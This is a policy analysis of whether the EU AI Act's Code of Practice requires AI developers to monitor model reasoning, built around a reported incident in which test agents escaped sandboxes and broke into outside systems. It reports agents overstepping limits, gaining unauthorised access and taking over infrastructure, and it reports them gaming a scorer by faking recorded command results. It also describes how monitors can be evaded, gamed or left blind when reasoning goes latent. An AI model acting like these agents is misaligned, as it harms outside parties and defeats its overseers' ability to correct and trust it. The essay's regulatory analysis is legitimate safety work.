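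OpenAI might prefer to use Astra as the reference model, since GPT-6 Sol is generally less capable and easier to monitor. But OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Sol the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that GPT-6 Sol may lack the new misalignment monitor for customers. A difference in mitigations can also rule out the exemption. Astra can't serve as a reference until the AI Office has Astra's Model Report.

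### No duty to keep reasoning monitorable

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says that observing a model's behaviour is critical under some regulatory regimes. Under the Code, it is critical only if the signatory has no other adequate way to keep the risk acceptable. No measure in the Code prohibits a training method or architecture for making reasoning harder to monitor. A signatory could even release a model that writes no reasoning, if its other mitigations are good enough and it reports the change.

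When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor, the Code requires a signatory that relies on its monitor to test the monitor more thoroughly, allow a wider safety margin and perhaps pay for stronger safeguards elsewhere. Unfortunately, a company can reduce the testing required by claiming that its monitor was never essential. The AI Office should therefore ask how the company would justify its position without any evidence from reasoning traces. A company whose alignment tests depend on those traces may lose much of its justification.

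### What is known about Astra's Model Report

No Model Report for Astra appears to be public, but that alone doesn't breach the Code. Under Measure 7.7, a signatory may send the report to the AI Office through a secure channel. Measure 10.2 requires it to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. OpenAI's system card contains much of what such a summary would have to include. It also mentions an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the decision to release Astra and contains details OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication. The Safeguards Report is part of OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, and its existence doesn't show what the company sent to the AI Office.

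The AI Office should have received the main facts about Astra early. A signatory must submit its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the signatory is acting in good faith, but the signatory must meanwhile provide an interim report with the information required by Measure 7.5 and its justification for accepting the risk. If Astra went on the EU market on 3 September, the full report was due no later than 24 September.

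It is not publicly known whether OpenAI met these deadlines, how wide a safety margin it used, or how much its justification depends on reasoning monitoring. The Commission's questions in the autumn about models becoming harder to monitor reveal little, since it may have asked them because OpenAI wrote too little about the problem in its report, or because it wrote enough to cause concern.

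## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: a monitor that was not running

In July 2026, two months before OpenAI released Astra, agents in one of its internal cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they were not running on that test. The Code probably did not require OpenAI to use them on the test, although it did require OpenAI to keep the risk acceptable by some means.

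### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, checks whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. OpenAI ran it without many of the safeguards in its customer products, to measure the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe a series of missed signals:

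- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **4 and 5 July:** Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
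- **8 July:** Agents set up a new board and got back onto the internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.
- **19 July:** A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI. The next day OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face, and on 21 July it went public.

The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from tools that watch networks and accounts, not from anyone reading the agents' reasoning.

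OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the new board. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

### What the agents' reasoning showed

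Many agents wrote openly that they were doing something wrong. One described its attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but noted that it might still solve the task. A second hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it took as authorisation. A few refused to take part, including one that concluded, "We should not."

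The traces also help explain the agents' motive. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI says attempts to find solutions online were a primary driver of the attack, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention, and investigators could hardly settle it from a log of the break-in alone.

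The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to fake the recorded results of their commands. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, all of them small tests as far as the researchers could tell. The agents showed no similar interest in disguising their chains of thought, which made their reasoning a better record than their actions in this respect. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have left their reasoning undisguised because OpenAI tries not to train on the content of traces, though they are not sure.

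For the investigation, the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, a weakness that also affects reasoning monitors. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless label, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. Anthropic found the same problem when it examined monitors after its own incidents.

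### OpenAI's claim about its monitor

OpenAI writes that its "currently deployed CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring system" "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and would have alerted security staff more than 24 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Davies and Bearman repeat the claim but add the word "likely".

No outsider is known to have checked it. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate "key findings", but OpenAI does not specify which ones.

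The claim also concerns OpenAI's system in late August, not the one it had in July. When OpenAI reviewed old runs, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI does not state whether the deployed system includes those improvements. If it does, the result mostly shows that the monitor can find a problem OpenAI already knows about. In OpenAI's earlier test of unfamiliar misbehaviour, fewer than half of the serious cases reached the level its reviewers mainly look at.

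The first confirmed breach of Hugging Face came early on 11 July, so the alert would have come by early on 10 July. But on 9 July the agents had already taken over an application that another organisation ran on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI also does not say whether the monitor would have raised the alarm before that.

An alert on 9 July might not have stopped the agents. Staff had linked suspicious activity to both ExploitGym and the message board on 27 June and let the run continue, and they might have done the same again.

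Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that finding incriminating reasoning in one transcript afterwards is very different from raising a useful alert among millions of transcripts as they appear. He is right that when misbehaviour is rare, most alerts are false alarms. But he based his analysis on a conference talk from early August and assumed that OpenAI's monitoring system had missed the agents. OpenAI later reported that its reasoning monitors were not running on these tests, so the incident is not evidence that they fail.

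The misbehaviour was also not rare in this case. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. Suppose there were 50,000, of which 1,200 used the message board, and that a monitor detected 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would have produced 1,080 genuine alerts and 488 false ones, so about 69% of alerts would have been genuine, compared with less than 1% in the earlier example of one million runs. The share would be much lower across all of OpenAI's research, but a team that looked at alerts from this test would soon have seen a pattern.

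OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible for the models involved in July, which wrote at length and hid little of their reasoning. But we can't infer much from it about how well the same monitor would work on Astra, which writes much less.

A monitor might have helped even earlier, during training. OpenAI's later review of reasoning traces found that complex cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both increased during training runs that contributed to the main model. OpenAI had monitors on "many" of its frontier training runs at the time, but it does not say whether they covered these runs and failed to detect the trend, or did not cover them.

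### What OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models of Astra's class, the requirement covers every workload with tools. The technical report sets a wider goal of monitoring all workloads in which a model is connected to tools, regardless of the model's capability.

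The company also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The whole process could take about an hour, which would probably have been fast enough in July, since the agents took almost 13 hours to go from their first command on a Hugging Face server to controlling large parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

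These are company policies, which OpenAI can change. If it wrote them into its Safety and Security Framework, Measure 1.2 of the Code would require OpenAI to keep monitoring until it revised the Framework.

### Which models were on the market

Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A third was involved in a later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

| Model | Part in the events | Market status |
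| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal research model | About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face | Never on the market, and OpenAI did not plan to release it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 5% of those agents | Commercially available |
| Another internal model, from the same family as Astra | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July | Not on the market, though Astra was released on 3 September |

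Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues mention the EU market. OpenAI sells its main models in the EU, so GPT-5.6 Sol was very probably available there.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters treats the incident as the work of an unreleased model and concludes that it probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also notes that Article 55 applies to models on the market, and that the main model was never on the market.

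That is a strong argument for the internal research model. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so the phrase is hard to apply to a laboratory test from which the agents escaped.

The argument does not work for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had already released the model when it was testing it. The actions of that model's agents were also significant on their own. One agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

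The internal models may not be fully exempt either. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. OpenAI describes the main research model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not reveal whether the two share a pre-training run. It says the third model differed from Astra in its *post-training*, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. If the third model and Astra share a pre-training run, the attack of 19 July arguably happened during Astra's development. OpenAI could reply that this reading would leave very little of the research exemption.

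### Whether the Code required the monitor

The Code applies well before release. Under recital (a), the model lifecycle includes development before a model goes on the market. A signatory must also have its Framework confirmed at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Measure 4.2 allows it to proceed with a model's development or use only if the systemic risks are acceptable.

The measures that refer most directly to hidden reasoning do not help much here. Measure 3.5 applies only once a model goes on the market, and even for GPT-5.6 Sol it requires a signatory only to consider reading the traces. Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, covers a model's whole lifecycle, so a company is not excused from protecting others against an agent under test just because the model has no release date.

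OpenAI therefore needed appropriate mitigations for GPT-5.6 Sol during the test. Until late June it could argue that the sandbox was enough, because it had tested the sandbox and did not know of the weaknesses the agents would use. By 5 July it had found evidence that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and it had already linked the suspicious activity of late June to ExploitGym. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing two days later. Its decision to rely on much the same arrangement again looks hard to defend, even without considering what it later learned about Hugging Face.

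A reasoning monitor would have been an obvious addition. OpenAI already ran one on most of its internal coding work, so it could hardly claim that the technique was too experimental. The Code requires thorough tests of what a model can do, which is a good reason to switch off safeguards that make it refuse. But a monitor that only reads the reasoning traces can stay on without lowering the model's score, as long as the model doesn't change its behaviour because it knows about the monitor.

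But OpenAI had other options, such as cutting every connection between the agents and outside systems or not resuming the test. It later found that the instructions and software used in its products can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Its *auto-review* system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. These safeguards might have made the test less informative, but the Code would have allowed them. The AI Office could therefore argue that OpenAI's mitigations were inadequate, but not that the Code specifically required a reasoning monitor.

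The security rules do not fill this gap. Appendix 4.4 covers insider threats, including from models themselves. It lists sandboxes as a way to reduce the risk of *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server, but it does not mention reasoning monitoring. The appendix supports Commitment 6, which, like point (d) of Article 55, protects the model and not outsiders such as Hugging Face.

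### Reporting under Commitment 9

Commitment 9 requires signatories to track, document and report serious incidents throughout the model lifecycle. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not name computer break-ins, and OpenAI might argue that the harm to Hugging Face was too limited to qualify.

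The Code makes that argument hard to defend. Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and gives cyberattacks as an example. The deadline would make little sense if such a breach were not a serious incident. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, so the attack succeeded and was not a "near miss".

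The term "near miss" fits the events of late June and early July better, because agents had taken control of an internal service but OpenAI knew of no harm to outsiders. Near misses do not have the same reporting deadline, but a signatory must still reassess its Framework under Measure 1.3 if they suggest that the risks from one of its models are unacceptable. The measure also covers incidents and near misses that involve "similar models", so the attack on Hugging Face may have given Anthropic and Google a reason to reassess their own Frameworks.

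A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. OpenAI found evidence of its model's involvement on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. It had made a public statement by then, but that does not replace a report to the AI Office, and OpenAI's August post does not mention such a report. The AI Office could not yet enforce the rules.

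The reporting deadline depends on what the company knows, so a company without a monitor may also have a later deadline. Recital (j) partly addresses this by calling for signatories to document relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because it may otherwise be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". That concern was justified here, since most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' virtual computers had been reset.

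The root cause analysis can follow after the first report. Under Measure 9.2, it must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including any failure of a mitigation. The measure does not mention chains of thought, but it would be strange to leave them out of an analysis of this incident, because OpenAI used them to identify all the main patterns of misbehaviour, from cheating to agents taking on one another's goals. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine how an agent's reasoning evolved during an incident and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

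A monitor that was switched off is harder to fit into the analysis, because OpenAI could say that it was never one of the mitigations for this test and so did not fail. The AI Office would probably still want to know why OpenAI had left it off, since the incident report must also cover the company's response.

The Commission's known public remarks do not make clear how the rules apply to tests before release. In July, an unnamed Commission official stressed that monitoring by developers is important but did not mention reasoning traces. Küsters wrote in August that the Commission had yet to address whether the AI Office could investigate such incidents with its current mandate and resources. He wants the Commission to use either the Code or guidance on Article 55 to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that arise from pre-market tests.

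## Proposals for an explicit duty, and the case against one

The Code gives providers several reasons to read their models' reasoning but doesn't require them to. An explicit rule could require a provider to run a reasoning monitor, to measure its models' monitorability and disclose the results, or to justify any decision that makes its models harder to monitor.

Three policy proposals from 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with disclosure and preserving monitorability. None centres on a duty to run a monitor, which is probably what most people would understand by a mandate. The proposals address AI companies and governments in general, so applying them to the Code takes some interpretation.

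### Why companies may not act alone

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) describes preserving monitorability as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if developers kept to designs that reason in text, but each may fear that a competitor will move to a cheaper design first.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies each earn €10 billion a year from agents that reason in text. If one switches to latent reasoning, it cuts its costs and wins customers, so it earns €12 billion and its rival earns €7 billion. If both switch, competition drives prices down and each earns €9 billion. Each company earns more by switching, whatever the other does, but when both switch they earn less than if neither had, and their agents are much harder to monitor.

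Delaney and colleagues consider three ways to preserve monitorability: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. The choice depends on how the monitorability tax, which is what a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable, compares with the benefit to society. If a company gained almost nothing by switching to a less monitorable design, a public promise might be enough. If it gained €2 billion a year, its competitors would want an enforced rule. Nobody knows how large the tax will be for designs that companies have yet to try at the frontier.

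Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend steps that make sense however large the monitorability tax is. They say developers should publish monitorability results in system cards, outside researchers should look for ways to monitor the next generation of designs, and governments should prepare to verify compliance before they have a rule to enforce. To do this, the AI Office would need the staff and tools to test a company's claims about its models' reasoning traces.

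The voluntary agreements of late 2026 are much more general. Companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment in critical areas, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral also joined a "Paris call" that commits them to some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed it and that its enforcement was unclear. Neither report mentions chains of thought, and a company could probably keep both promises without reading any.

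An EU rule would reach further than most domestic laws because the AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But a new duty in the Code would bind only signatories, so it would solve the coordination problem only among them.

### A duty to run a monitor

Under this rule, a provider would have to use an automated system to read the reasoning traces and actions of any agent that could cause systemic harm, and make sure someone could stop the agent in time. OpenAI's internal policy since the Hugging Face incident, which covers tool use and sets deadlines for responding to alerts, is a ready model.

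The AI Office could ask what share of traffic the monitor covers and how fast staff respond. To find out whether the monitor works, the Office would have to test it, for example by having evaluators instruct some agents to misbehave and checking whether the monitor raises an alert. Davies and Bearman note that such exercises have already found weaknesses in monitor coverage, citing METR's October 2026 tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

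A company could satisfy an explicit duty to monitor reasoning with a poor monitor. If it set the monitor to flag only weapons research, a calendar agent could delete its test unnoticed. It could also set the alert threshold so high that staff rarely had to respond. The AI Office could require a minimum detection rate, but that would give companies a score to game. Even a good monitor could not detect a plan if the reasoning trace were empty.

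A binding legal duty would give companies a clearer basis for processing the personal data in customers' traces than a promise in a voluntary code does.

### A duty to measure and disclose

Davies and Bearman want developers to report on each of the five conditions in their audit, quarterly or with every new model. To measure uplift for the calendar agent, its provider would set up three monitors, one given only actions, one given only reasoning and one given everything, and publish how much misbehaviour each caught. At least one scenario should involve biased reasoning, such as an agent that rationalises its action as allowed.

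The provider would also publish faithfulness scores from before and after post-training, to show whether that stage had made the traces less faithful. It would have to disclose any material difference between the monitor it tested and the one it runs in production.

Measure 7.5 already requires signatories to tell the AI Office about material changes. Regular figures would also show declines in monitorability that happen in steps too small to report individually. If a monitor's detection rate fell by two percentage points every quarter, a company could call each fall immaterial even though the total over two years would be 16 points.

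To check the figures, the AI Office would need better access than an ordinary customer has. OpenAI gives users of its programming interface only summaries of the reasoning, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they run. Google displays full reasoning in one of its developer consoles but sends only a cryptographically signed token through its programming interface. Davies and Bearman therefore want companies to give raw traces to qualified third parties, including governments, accredited researchers and evaluators embedded in the companies.

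They also recommend that embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation repeat their audit with deeper access. The AI Office could commission a similar audit, since it may appoint outside experts when it evaluates a model. Those experts would need to be able to interpret the traces themselves. When OpenAI reported on a case of misaligned agents in October 2026, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' reasoning, presumably because the original was hard to understand.

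Even accurate figures can mislead. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* presents its measure as an early warning and notes that other tests must cover models that plan a safe response and then produce a harmful one. A low score can also understate how well monitoring works. In a LessWrong discussion of *A concrete roadmap towards safety cases*, one commenter points out that a model may invent reasons for its everyday answers and yet be unable to cause a catastrophe without reasoning that a monitor can read.

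Disclosure can also have no effect. OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability and released the model despite heavy criticism. Davies and Bearman see this as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. But OpenAI published the system card with the release, so most of the criticism came too late to affect the decision. If a company had to give the figures to the AI Office some weeks before release, they would be more likely to influence that decision.

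### A duty to justify any loss of monitorability

This duty would apply earlier, when a company decides how to build or train a model. Korbak and colleagues proposed a mild version in 2025, recommending that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind go further in an essay that Davies and Bearman summarise, and would require a developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that monitorability has not declined.

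Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks only for disclosure, but its disclosures would supply much of what a regulator needs to judge a justification. It has three parts:

- Companies would regularly report how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, and have outsiders verify the reports. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth, which Sheffield and colleagues have defined in a form suited to the purpose.
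- About every six months, they would publish their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run experiments of their own and report to the public.
- They would publish a policy stating which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is harmless after all, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

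Suppose the company behind the calendar agent develops a model that passes each piece of text through its layers four times. Redwood suggests reporting depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. If the open model's depth is 12,000 steps and the new model's is 48,000, the company would report "four times", without publishing the number of layers or how it connects them. Under a duty to justify, it would have to show that its monitors still work or that the gain is worth the loss in monitoring.

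Redwood believes a third party could verify such a report without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. The AI Office has stronger powers, since it can demand documents and a signatory must already describe its architecture in the Model Report. But Redwood also wants to cover internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, and the AI Act's research exemption would protect many of these prototypes from the AI Office.

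Redwood Research has good reason to include prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily early in its research. An online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is slang for latent reasoning), shows why the timing matters. One participant would let companies use any architecture as long as a monitor can still catch the model attempting sophisticated sabotage. The monitor could use any method the company has for inspecting the model's internal states. A company that failed could improve its monitor or undo the change that caused the problem.

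Another participant replies that by then the company has a finished model and a strong incentive to release it, so it will dispute the test instead of paying for a new training run. The harm might also appear only over several generations of models, when the company already depends on the design. The first participant thinks it is easier to stop a design once there is clear evidence against it, which is true if the evidence arrives in time. A duty to justify could require both a report on the architecture before a large training run and a test of the monitor afterwards.

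However, a company could report an unchanged architecture and still lose monitorability through training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a new cause of this loss, rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants. The loss can be accidental, and a company can't justify a decision it doesn't know it has made. Depth can also miss some ways agents might pass information to each other without text.

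The word "justify" is another weak point. A company could argue that a new design is cheaper, more capable and better aligned, and the AI Office would find it hard to refuse without a standard for weighing these benefits against the loss. But if a stricter rule held back latent reasoning for some years and then gave way to competitive pressure, companies might all adopt the new designs at once, with little experience of making them safe.

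### Objections and replies

The most common objection in principle is that the Code should set outcomes and let companies choose the techniques. A company usually understands its own agents better than a regulator does, and may know that a sealed environment would protect the public better than a monitor and cost half as much. If the law requires the monitor, the company will pay for that first and spend what is left on the more effective safeguard. And if every company relies on the same technique, a model or an attacker that learns to defeat it can do so at all of them.

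The reply to this objection is that regulators cannot rely on outcomes alone when the outcome is a catastrophe that has not happened yet. The Code already requires evaluations and access to traces for this reason. A duty to monitor could also allow equivalent alternatives, as the Code's security rules do. If it did not, the objection would be a good one. The objection has little force against a disclosure duty, which governs what companies report, not how they build their models.

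A more practical worry is that an explicit duty could become obsolete. Astra already writes out much less reasoning than its predecessor, and a rule drafted in 2026 might take effect when the most capable models reason largely in latent form. Companies would then have to monitor nearly empty traces to comply with the law, using staff who could have worked on better methods.

A change of architecture that moved reasoning out of text would defeat a duty to run a monitor that reads only text. Disclosure and justification would matter more during such a change, because they would reveal it. The drafters could also avoid tying the rule to text. The definition of monitorability in *Beyond Training*, for example, covers raw traces, summaries and internal activations. A duty to provide some tested means of detecting harmful plans would still apply after the change, although there is no guarantee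 that a company could meet it.

A required score would encourage developers to game the test. If a model had to reach 0.8 on a monitorability test before release, its developer could choose easy scenarios, or train the model until it wrote out its bad intentions only in scenarios that resembled the test. The developer might do this without meaning to cheat, by keeping whichever version scored best. The rule would then have made the model's reasoning traces less reliable as evidence, which is worse than having no score.

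Davies and Bearman respond by specifying what to disclose but not which tests to run, and by asking for several indicators, since a company that games one will tend to produce inconsistent results. This flexibility means that nobody can compare companies properly. A reasonable compromise would be for outsiders to run a small set of common tests, with secret questions, alongside the company's own tests. The AI Office should treat a bad result as a reason to investigate rather than an automatic bar to release, because a pass mark creates most of the pressure to cheat.

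Companies also have a legitimate interest in secrecy. A competitor could train its own model on raw traces, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Details of an architecture may be worth billions, and a leak cannot be undone. Rivals could infer even from a published depth figure that a company had moved to a looped design.

Most of these objections apply to publishing the information, not to giving it to the regulator. Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office Publishes The Final Version* explains that the Code's documentation form already covers architecture and training methods, and that authorities must keep what they receive confidential. Redwood's interviews would limit how many outsiders see a design. Each person who gains access still poses some risk, and Redwood accepts that its proposal would expose some intellectual property.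 Under a sensible rule, test results would be published, while traces and architecture details would stay confidential.

The hardest objection to answer is that a mandatory monitor may give false assurance. A month without alerts can mean that the agents behaved well or that they stopped writing down their plans, and a company that already meets its legal duty by running the monitor has little reason to find out which. Its directors may approve riskier uses, and after an accident the company could cite the monitor as proof that it had taken care.

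The drafters could reduce this danger by requiring companies to report what their monitors miss and to show that the risk would stay acceptable if the monitors failed. They could also state that running a monitor does not by itself prove that a company's mitigations are adequate. But busy officials and customers tend to remember that a safeguard exists and forget its error rate, and no drafting will fully prevent that.

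On balance, the case for regular disclosure to the AI Office is good. Disclosure would be a small burden on companies and would be useful even if reasoning monitoring turned out to have no future. A duty to justify major changes of architecture is also worth having, though it needs a better way to detect harm from training. A duty to run a monitor makes sense only for agents that could do serious damage, and only if a company may use an equally effective alternative.

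### How the rules could change

**AI Office guidance** would be the quickest route, because signatories must interpret the safety chapter in line with it. The AI Office is already explaining the Code measure by measure. On 17 July 2026, it told signatories how analysing the use of models after release can support post-market monitoring, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Measure 3.5 already required monitoring after release, so a German trade article, Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, overstates the change when it describes a shift from one-off tests to continuous observation. Neither account mentions chains of thought.

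The same meeting dealt with "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company release a riskier model if competitors have already released comparably unsafe ones. Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office would accept such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. If the Office keeps to this, a company could not excuse a model that is hard to monitor just because its rivals' models are no better, which would ease the coordination problem without any new duty.

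In October, DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, published a longer interpretation of one part of the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the wording, context and purpose of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and turns the analysis into a checklist. The report isn't about model reasoning, but a similar one on Measure 3.5 or 5.1 could explain when a signatory ought to read traces. Such guidance can clarify existing duties but can't add new ones.

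A revision of the Code could introduce an explicit duty. Article 56 of the AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes of practice, particularly as new standards emerge. The drafters could expand the passages that mention chains of thought, for instance by turning the example in Measure 7.5 into a standing list of figures. But the first Code took three public drafts and many months, and companies can decline to sign a stricter version. DG CNECT was still interpreting the July 2025 text at the end of October 2026, which suggests that its priority then was clarification, though a revision may also have been in preparation.

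**Harmonised standards** would carry more legal weight than the Code, because a company that met one would gain a presumption of conformity that the Code does not give. They also tend to take a long time to develop. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems partly to allow time for standards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Those rules are separate from the ones for general-purpose models, but reasoning monitoring has the added problem that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. An early standard could more easily specify how to report a monitorability test than what result a model must achieve. The Commission's continued work on the Code in autumn 2026 suggests that no standard had yet replaced it.

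**Common rules** would bind every provider, including Meta and others that have not signed the Code. Under Article 56, the Commission may adopt them through an implementing act if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate, so the AI Office would have to reverse that assessment. The Code's treatment of reasoning monitoring as optional would hardly be enough to justify a reversal. The AI Office would have a better argument if several signatories followed the Code, released models that nobody could monitor, and had no other reliable way to control them.
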